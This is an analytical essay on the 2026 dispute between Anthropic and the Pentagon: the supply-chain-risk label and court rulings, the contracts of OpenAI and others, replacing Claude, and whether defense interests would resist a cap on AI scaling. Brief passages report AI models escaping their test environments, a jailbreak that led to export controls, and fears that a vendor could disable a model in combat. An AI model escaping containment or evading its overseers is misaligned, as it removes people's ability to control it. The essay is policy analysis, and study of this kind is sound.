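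Supporters of the policy argue that Congress, the courts and the President already limit what the armed forces may do, and that a company should not add to those limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" and leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

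### Anthropic's two refusals

By January, Anthropic had given up most of its limits on Pentagon work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

Chief executive Dario Amodei explained the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering. He thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. For example, an agency might use a model to combine large amounts of commercially available data on Americans, all of it bought legally.

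He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill people. Unlike the surveillance argument, which would get stronger as models improved, this one would weaken, so he was partly objecting to the timing.

Amodei did not ask to approve individual operations. He wrote publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael gave a different account, saying that at one December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. That would be a serious problem in combat. The court found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions.

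### The ultimatum and the label

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but would not give a vendor a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods for national defense. In a letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

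Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

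The last measure was by far the most dangerous to Anthropic. Pentagon contracts were a tiny part of its revenue, but many of its other customers sell to the military and would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the dispute, and it estimated that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Robert Gates could threaten Lockheed in 2009 because Lockheed depended on Pentagon orders. A ban on contractors' other dealings with a company would let a defense secretary make a comparable threat even if the company did not depend on those orders.

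Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. Michael argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a military operation, and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports said the company had raised the matter with Palantir after the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

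On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He is unlikely to have written that to someone he considered a saboteur.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks hours after Hegseth's post. Chief executive Sam Altman later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI said its limits ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. After a public backlash, Altman announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had agreed to add a term that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

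These limits resemble the two that Anthropic had lost its contract over. Tillipman says the difference is who interprets them. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets. She also worries about the word "intentionally", because the Pentagon could describe information about Americans as a by-product of some other task. If OpenAI objected, it would probably have to argue its case months later.

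OpenAI kept some technical control. It said the models would run only in the cloud, its own staff with security clearances would be involved, and it would operate the safety software and could check for violations itself. Anthropic had much less control. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model once it was running there. So if the Pentagon had mainly feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's deal should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

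Altman told staff that OpenAI does "not get to make operational decisions", and he hoped the Pentagon would tolerate the safety software because OpenAI's models were good. He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. A rival willing to do that limits how far OpenAI can insist on its own terms.

The agreement also places OpenAI engineers with combatant commands and other military units to help them install and use the system. The engineers will learn what each headquarters needs, and its staff will come to depend on them. Over several years, that could tie the Pentagon to OpenAI more closely than a $200 million ceiling does. A section on "System Oversight" might show what the engineers or the company may refuse, but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept.

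### "Minimal refusal rates"

One document The Intercept obtained, a version of the 2025 contract's third amendment, defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test and refine these models for the Pentagon.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the Pentagon removed the phrase at OpenAI's request. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would still be true if an earlier version had included it.

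The evidence does not settle the matter. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of the amendment that day, but the signatures may refer to a different draft. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same title, but the government redacted the section's text. Neither side has released the version it calls correct.

The denials may be accurate, but Evans confirmed that the Pentagon proposed the language, which fits Hegseth's instruction to use models without policy constraints. Part of the request is reasonable, because prioritizing drone strikes is a normal military task and the public version of ChatGPT refuses to help with it. Heidy Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". That may overstate it, since "minimal" could allow refusals of clearly illegal requests, but the released text contains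 no such exception.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The first is a 2010 law in the defense code. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Actions under the second can be challenged only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
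| 26 March | District court, California | Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the 2010-law label |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The judges refused to suspend the 2018-law label |
| 27 August | District court, California | Lin ruled for Anthropic and struck down the 2010-law label and the ban on contractors |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the 2018-law label by two votes to one |
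| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On that reasoning, a war makes it easier for the Pentagon to remove a supplier, even one whose product it is using in that war.

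The final rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority that this requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

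Katsas also answered Anthropic's point that it has no remote switch. He replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He assumes that the armed forces will keep replacing their models with newer ones. If they used one version for years, Anthropic would have no further chance to shape the model's behavior.

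The judges also disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The ultimatum supports Katsas, because it suggests Anthropic could have avoided the label by signing. But a company that refuses a term normally loses the contract and keeps its other customers, so the breadth of Hegseth's ban is easier to explain as punishment.

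Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, also criticizes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain of where they stand.

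No judge ordered the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Judge Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business even if it had won both cases. Her ruling protects Anthropic's far larger trade with everyone else, including defense contractors for their work outside the Pentagon.

Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier writes in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.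 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the petition because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon began removing Claude long before the litigation ended. On 5 March its chief information officer gave military offices 180 days, until the start of September, to take Anthropic's products off their systems.

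Google and xAI soon agreed to put their models on classified networks as well. By May, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI also had such agreements. Little is public about the terms. The Google and xAI documents released so far contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September he said that it was about 90 percent complete, that Palantir's Maven had switched "months ago" and that he expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He added that the label still stood despite Lin's August ruling because the D.C. Circuit had not suspended it. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon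 had stopped using Claude, after missing its original end-of-August target because so many systems contained it, according to a Korean summary of the story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

Replacing Anthropic took a little over seven months, while Anthropic had needed 18 months just to get its Top Secret clearance. The replacement went faster partly because Google's systems and Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models already had approval for highly classified work. Palantir also kept Maven's maps, data connections and screens in place and changed the model underneath. Users had come to depend mostly on Maven, so their dependence did not give Anthropic much protection.

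Michael said soldiers liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the change had no operational impact, according to Stan. Both men have reasons to describe the change as painless. One official told Vincent that a task that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil's limits rather than its models, because the platform cannot run the official's own AI agents or connect to email.

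In March the switch had looked much harder. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. So for a few months the Pentagon could not easily do without Claude. Anthropic could not turn this dependence into bargaining power, partly because it had promised an orderly handover and partly because officials were prepared to take the technology anyway.

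The break disrupted some contractors' business. Trade associations told Lin's court of "partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and of members rebuilding products that contained Anthropic's work. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, law firms were still advising contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may do so even though no court has upheld a ban on using them in unrelated work.

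### What a supplier can hold on to

The Pentagon's demand for AI continued after it lost its main supplier, and probably grew. It went from one model in Maven to several, and added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil in August. Michael called relying on a single model from any company a mistake, because the leader in AI changes "every month". Using several models is a sensible precaution, and it also gives the Pentagon an interest in having several companies keep improving their models.

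Anthropic had more allies in court than most dismissed contractors could expect. Four large technology trade groups, retired senior officers, former judges, civil liberties organisations and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it, though the trade groups were mainly defending their members against sudden blacklisting. The support did not persuade the Pentagon to accept the two limits, and Anthropic's rivals took the work while their employees were backing Anthropic in court.

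The case does not prove that the Pentagon could replace any supplier so easily. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials that month, in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. At the same time, the government was defending in court its claim that Anthropic was a danger to national security.

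Officials could do without Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models that could do much the same work. They seem to have been less willing to give up Mythos. A developer that wants to impose limits on the Pentagon therefore needs a model its rivals can't match, which gives even a cautious company a reason to keep training more capable models.

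## Would these interests resist a halt to scaling?

Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) argued in 2026 that without Anthropic's Mythos it would be far harder to detect and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency kept using the model. In mid-July the Air Force told its big contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to disregard that instruction for now.

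People who need the best available model, as those NSA officials did, would lose a great deal from a halt. Defense contracts would make a halt harder only if there are many such people, or if a few of them have strong influence over the decision.

### The case that they would

The best argument for resistance does not need large sums of money or a factory in every state:

1. The armed forces and intelligence agencies now plan around a steady supply of better models.
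2. A halt would cut off that supply, and the models they already have could not make up for the loss.
3. The officials who would lose are also the ones a president would ask about the cost of a halt.
4. Their advice would block some halts that commercial lobbying and fear of China would not have blocked anyway.

In Gordon Adams's iron triangle, officials, companies and legislators need one another, but in this argument a few officials could be enough to resist a halt. If Congress considered a limit on training, Pentagon leaders would testify about what the military would lose, much as the nuclear laboratories' directors testified about the test ban. Under the 2025 agreements, developers could already have briefed those leaders on what the next models would do.

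### Plans that assume better models

President Trump signed two directives in June 2026 that support the claim about planning. In the first, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, he wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He told the NSA director to use classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

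The scheme is voluntary. Under Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or permits for developing or releasing new models. A legal cap on training would be a mandatory rule of that kind, so officials could not use the order to impose one. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

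A few days later Trump issued a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors, and 90 days to plan secure computing centers that could support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". He also ordered a training curriculum, a test range and a reserve of outside AI experts, though the centers and the test range depend on money from Congress.

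At least one office has moved faster than Hegseth's 30-day rule requires. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

This is good evidence that the agencies expect new models, but weaker evidence that they need them. One aim of the memorandum is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to officials. A halt would help, because the agencies could catch up while no newer models came out.

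### A cap on training computation

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and model reviews in place. Their bill would also ban superintelligence outright. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The published summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions neither a limit on computation nor an exemption for the armed forces.

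A numerical cap is easier to analyse, so suppose that Congress forbade anyone in the United States to train a model with more than $10^{27}$ operations. The computation in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed each chip sustains and the length of the run. If a chip sustains $10^{15}$ operations a second, then 100,000 chips would reach the cap in ten million seconds, or about 116 days:

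$$10^{5}\text{ chips} \times 10^{15}\text{ operations per second} \times 10^{7}\text{ seconds} = 10^{27}\text{ operations}$$

A company with a million such chips would get there in under 12 days.

The way Congress drafts the cap would affect who objects. Congress could count all the computation that ever went into a model, including later training on specialized data. If the cap were $10^{27}$ operations and a developer had used $9 \times 10^{26}$ on a model, only $10^{26}$ would remain for adapting it. Nobody could lawfully do further training on a model that had already passed the cap, so the Pentagon could use such a model but not tune it on its own intelligence reports.

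Congress could also restrict research into better training methods, as MIRI proposes. Otherwise, developers could keep improving their models under the cap, and the Pentagon would still receive new releases.

| Who | Loss under a cap that covers everyone | Position if the military could train above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO | Fewer new releases to install | Would manage the only lawful route to larger models |
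| Armed services | Better agents and planning tools they hope for later | Small gain |
| NSA and Cyber Command | An advantage in finding software flaws | Large gain |
| Integrators | Some future products | Could sell work on larger, classified models |
| Developers | The larger models investors expect | Would need a defense contract to build them |
| Planned government computing centers | Training of frontier models | Could host the largest training runs in the country |

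### Who could live with a cap

The CDAO would lose some of its work, but Hegseth told it to base future funding mainly on how much people use AI, and a cap would not reduce use. The office would also still have plenty to do. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force needs new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators will be comfortable with AI agents. A few years without larger models might even help, since the people writing the doctrine would know which models it had to cover.

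Commanders already have AI models they can use in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US forces planned the first strikes on Iran with Claude and Maven, and that the pace of those strikes was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A general could still tell Congress that the next model would do better, or that an enemy might get it first, but could hardly claim that a cap on scaling would leave the armed forces without useful AI.

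Cyber units depend more on new models. A system that helps plan strikes this year will probably still work next year, whereas a model that finds software flaws becomes less useful as defenders use similar models to fix them. In 2026, officials were testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. The NSA probably has the largest military stake in scaling, and its director also decides which models the June order covers. The claim that existing models could not make up for a halt to scaling is therefore true of a small but influential group.

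Integrators would keep most of their work, but they would care how Congress counted computation. A strict count could stop a firm like Scale AI from adapting existing models to military planning.

The planned government centers are harder to judge, since nobody knows how much training the Pentagon wants to do in them. Suppose that Congress gave it the whole $29.5 billion it requested for its AI Arsenal, and that each chip cost $50,000 once installed, buildings included. That would pay for 590,000 chips. If the Pentagon set aside a tenth of them for training, they would need about 196 days to reach the cap:

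$$\frac{10^{27}\text{ operations}}{59{,}000 \times 10^{15}\text{ operations per second}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{7}\text{ seconds} \approx 196\text{ days}$$

If it used all 590,000 chips to train a single frontier model, it would reach the cap in about 20 days. Either way, the centers could justify their cost by running existing models. A moratorium on building AI data centers, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office proposed in a separate bill in March 2026, would threaten them much more if it covered government sites.

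Developers would lose the most from a halt, yet several of their leaders have called for slower development. The Hungarian daily Népszava reports in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis later joined the call. The four lead the companies that received the Pentagon's four 2025 awards, or in Hassabis's case Google's AI laboratory. Hassabis has also argued for a federal agency to oversee frontier AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports.

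Their statements are weak evidence of what their lobbyists would do. An executive can sincerely want a limit that binds every rival and still oppose a bill that exempts one of them, and publicly supporting a slowdown carries little risk until a bill has the votes to pass. Still, it is hard to argue that defense contracts had made these four men publicly hostile to slowing down.

### What a military exemption would do

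Congress could try to avoid a fight with the Pentagon by exempting military AI training from the cap. The European Union's AI Act offers a precedent, since it excludes defense entirely (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

Exempting the military from a halt would satisfy most Pentagon officials, but it could create a constituency that the contracts have not yet produced. OpenAI and Google can do without the Pentagon's money today because commercial customers pay for each larger model. If only the armed forces could lawfully order larger models, any developer that wanted to keep scaling would need a defense contract. Its research staff would then depend on the Pentagon almost as much as Anduril's engineers do, and would have good reason to lobby for a bigger program.

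Commercial customers would not get the resulting models, so taxpayers would have to pay far more than $200 million per developer. Congress might refuse, but if it agreed, the program would probably have a budget line, an office and several dependent suppliers within a few years.

The exemption would also defeat the purpose of a halt meant for safety. A model that could escape human control would be no safer in a military data center, and it might have access to weapons. China would have no reason to sign an agreement under which American laboratories kept training models for the Pentagon.

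A narrower exemption would weaken the halt much less. Congress could let the armed forces adapt existing models to military data without counting the extra computation, up to some limit. That would meet most of the services' and integrators' needs without allowing a new generation of models. The NSA would still object, but without its most useful allies.

### Would soldiers prefer steadier models?

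People who must trust a system in combat have reasons to want one they know well. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026) described a split between the Defense Department's leadership and some of its officers. Frazier wanted thoroughly vetted models partly because AI weapons may interact in ways nobody can predict or control. A four-day gap between a model's release and its military use leaves little time for rigorous testing.

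But officers who want a stable model would probably be indifferent to a halt, because they can keep last year's version while developers train the next one, just as armies keep older radios and trucks. Their indifference weakens the resistance to a halt without adding support for one. Hegseth, not these officers, sets the policy, and he made the latest models a buying criterion.

People responsible for testing might be more likely to support a halt. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to test their AI systems for reliability and to write standard testing methods. Every new model adds to that work. An evaluation office that had fallen behind could gain from a pause, but offices rarely lobby for less work, and the Pentagon had already halved its operational testing staff.

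### Can the government stop a model?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump disavowed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department suspended access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so it shut both models off for everyone.

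Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had not explained its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and said the method turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It still complied with the directive, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

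The directive to Anthropic was probably based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere from a product already on sale.

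Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the department had not formally consulted other agencies and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary license applications, but S&P Global (2026) reports that Commerce does not need their approval for this kind of letter. So if the Pentagon or the NSA had wanted to save the models, the procedure gave them no formal chance to object.

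The interruption lasted two and a half weeks. In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters story. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

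This is strong evidence that the state can stop the sale of a model overnight, even one available to hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence that the state could halt scaling, because the directive restricted access, not training, and Anthropic's researchers could have worked on the next model throughout.

Export controls might still slow training indirectly. Anthropic warned that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the same standard to every company. A developer that could not sell a new model would struggle to pay for the next one. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

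Anthropic was also an easy target. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk three months earlier, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling it out. Commerce has not shown that it would treat a favored supplier the same way. If a developer had engineers in several combatant commands, its military customers might speak up for it, formally or informally.

### Officials who want control more than speed

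The withdrawal supports another objection, that officials care less about faster progress than about deciding what happens to the results. Michael Klare reads the two June directives this way, as "a more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which the administration largely let companies do as they liked (Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In the memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company could disable a model the armed forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly break the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed.

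Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). When Trump floated an "AI Force" in September, he promised to "cherish" AI and "watch over it, as it grows", but also to look for "BAD" (Graham 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*).

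Officials who want control might accept a halt they ran themselves. A pause by executive action, with the NSA deciding who may train which models, would increase their power. They would be more likely to fight the Sanders and Casar bill, which would have a new agency monitor frontier systems and remove dangerous capabilities such as unauthorized hacking. The Pentagon and the NSA would have to share decisions about tools they now control. This would be an ordinary dispute over agency authority, and it could happen even if no defense contractor took part.

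Congress has also given the Pentagon duties that favor caution. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a steering committee of senior officials to form policy on the evaluation and risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An amendment that reached the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have had the CDAO track China's progress toward such systems. The resulting reports might persuade legislators that the race is too close to stop, but they might also help check whether China was keeping to an agreement.

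Officials can want both control and speed, however. On 29 September the White House presented an executive order on superintelligence together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials seem to want the most powerful models to be built and to have the first claim on them. That position would allow them to delay a release by weeks, but not to stop development for years.

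### Does defense add anything to commercial pressure?

The strongest objection is that developers get nearly all their money from commercial customers and investors, so they would fight an unwelcome cap whether or not they had Pentagon contracts. If a halt overcame that opposition, the small added influence of $200 million awards would hardly stop it.

Defense officials could strengthen resistance to a halt with their authority rather than with money. A senator who distrusts technology billionaires may still listen to a general. Developers can't easily buy that kind of credibility, but they gain some of it when officials describe their products as vital to the country.

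Pentagon officials argued against slowing down in September 2026, and more firmly than the companies. At a defense industry conference, Michael dismissed a viral warning by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, as part of a "doom loop" (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). He thought the free market, cooperation across the industry and contact with the government could deal with the harms. After the four AI leaders had spoken in favor of slowing, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race the United States must not lose.

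A week later, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This is an objection to the US slowing down alone, so it leaves open what the department would think of a verified agreement with China.

These are the clearest military statements on pausing, but the three officials were responding to warnings and general calls for restraint, and none of them addressed a specific cap or treaty in these remarks. No major defense trade association seems to have published a position on the Sanders and Casar bill. The closest thing to one from the defense industry is the hostility of individual executives, such as Palantir's Shyam Sankar, towards people who fear AI.

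Contracts also seem unlikely to have produced the officials' views. In May 2023, two years before the large awards, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, mentioned those who advocated "taking a knee for six months" and answered "No" (Demarest 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). OpenAI still banned military use of its models at the time. Sherman's successors gave much the same answer in 2026, when the department had contracts with several developers and more than two million people used GenAI.mil in a single week.

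Over those three years, officials gained concrete examples to bring to the argument. Sherman could speak only of what AI might do for the armed forces, but a commander can now describe a campaign, and an NSA official can name a model that finds flaws others miss. Legislators may find these examples more persuasive than a general fear of falling behind. But the same examples show how much the armed forces can do with models that a cap would leave in place.

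Contracts can even make companies easier to restrain. In August 2026, after AI models had escaped their test environments, the White House worked with firms on secret safety measures, and large technology companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). A company that wants to stay on good terms with a government customer may accept rules it would otherwise fight. This works only if the government wants the rules, and this administration opposed a general slowdown.

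Support from the Pentagon does not guarantee the developers a sympathetic majority in Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the danger of a runaway AI applied to the Pentagon as much as to anyone else, and that the department had so far avoided its responsibility to assess such risks. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, asked Congress to pass new AI rules without delay. However, the members most likely to work on defense bills also hear from Pentagon officials most often.

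### Other armed forces

Armed forces outside the United States also buy from AI developers. France's defense ministry has a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military purchasing notices mentioned DeepSeek's models. Officials in each country would have to accept an agreed halt. A cap set at the scale of the largest American models would probably not restrict Mistral for some time, so French officials might find it easy to support. They would have more reason to object to a lower cap, which could leave them permanently dependent on American models.

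China is the harder case. Some American officials respond to calls for a slowdown by asking "What about China?" because they fear losing a lead they estimate at about six months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The United States could lose that lead even under an agreement that both countries kept. If the agreement capped training above the scale of the best American models, Chinese developers could keep scaling up until they reached the cap too. If the cap were below that scale, American agencies would keep models that no Chinese company could lawfully match, and Beijing would have little reason to sign.

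Negotiators could try to get around this by also limiting the military use of existing models. That would add to the opposition the armed services, integrators and commanders who could have accepted a cap on training, because they would lose far more by giving up Maven than by never getting its next model.
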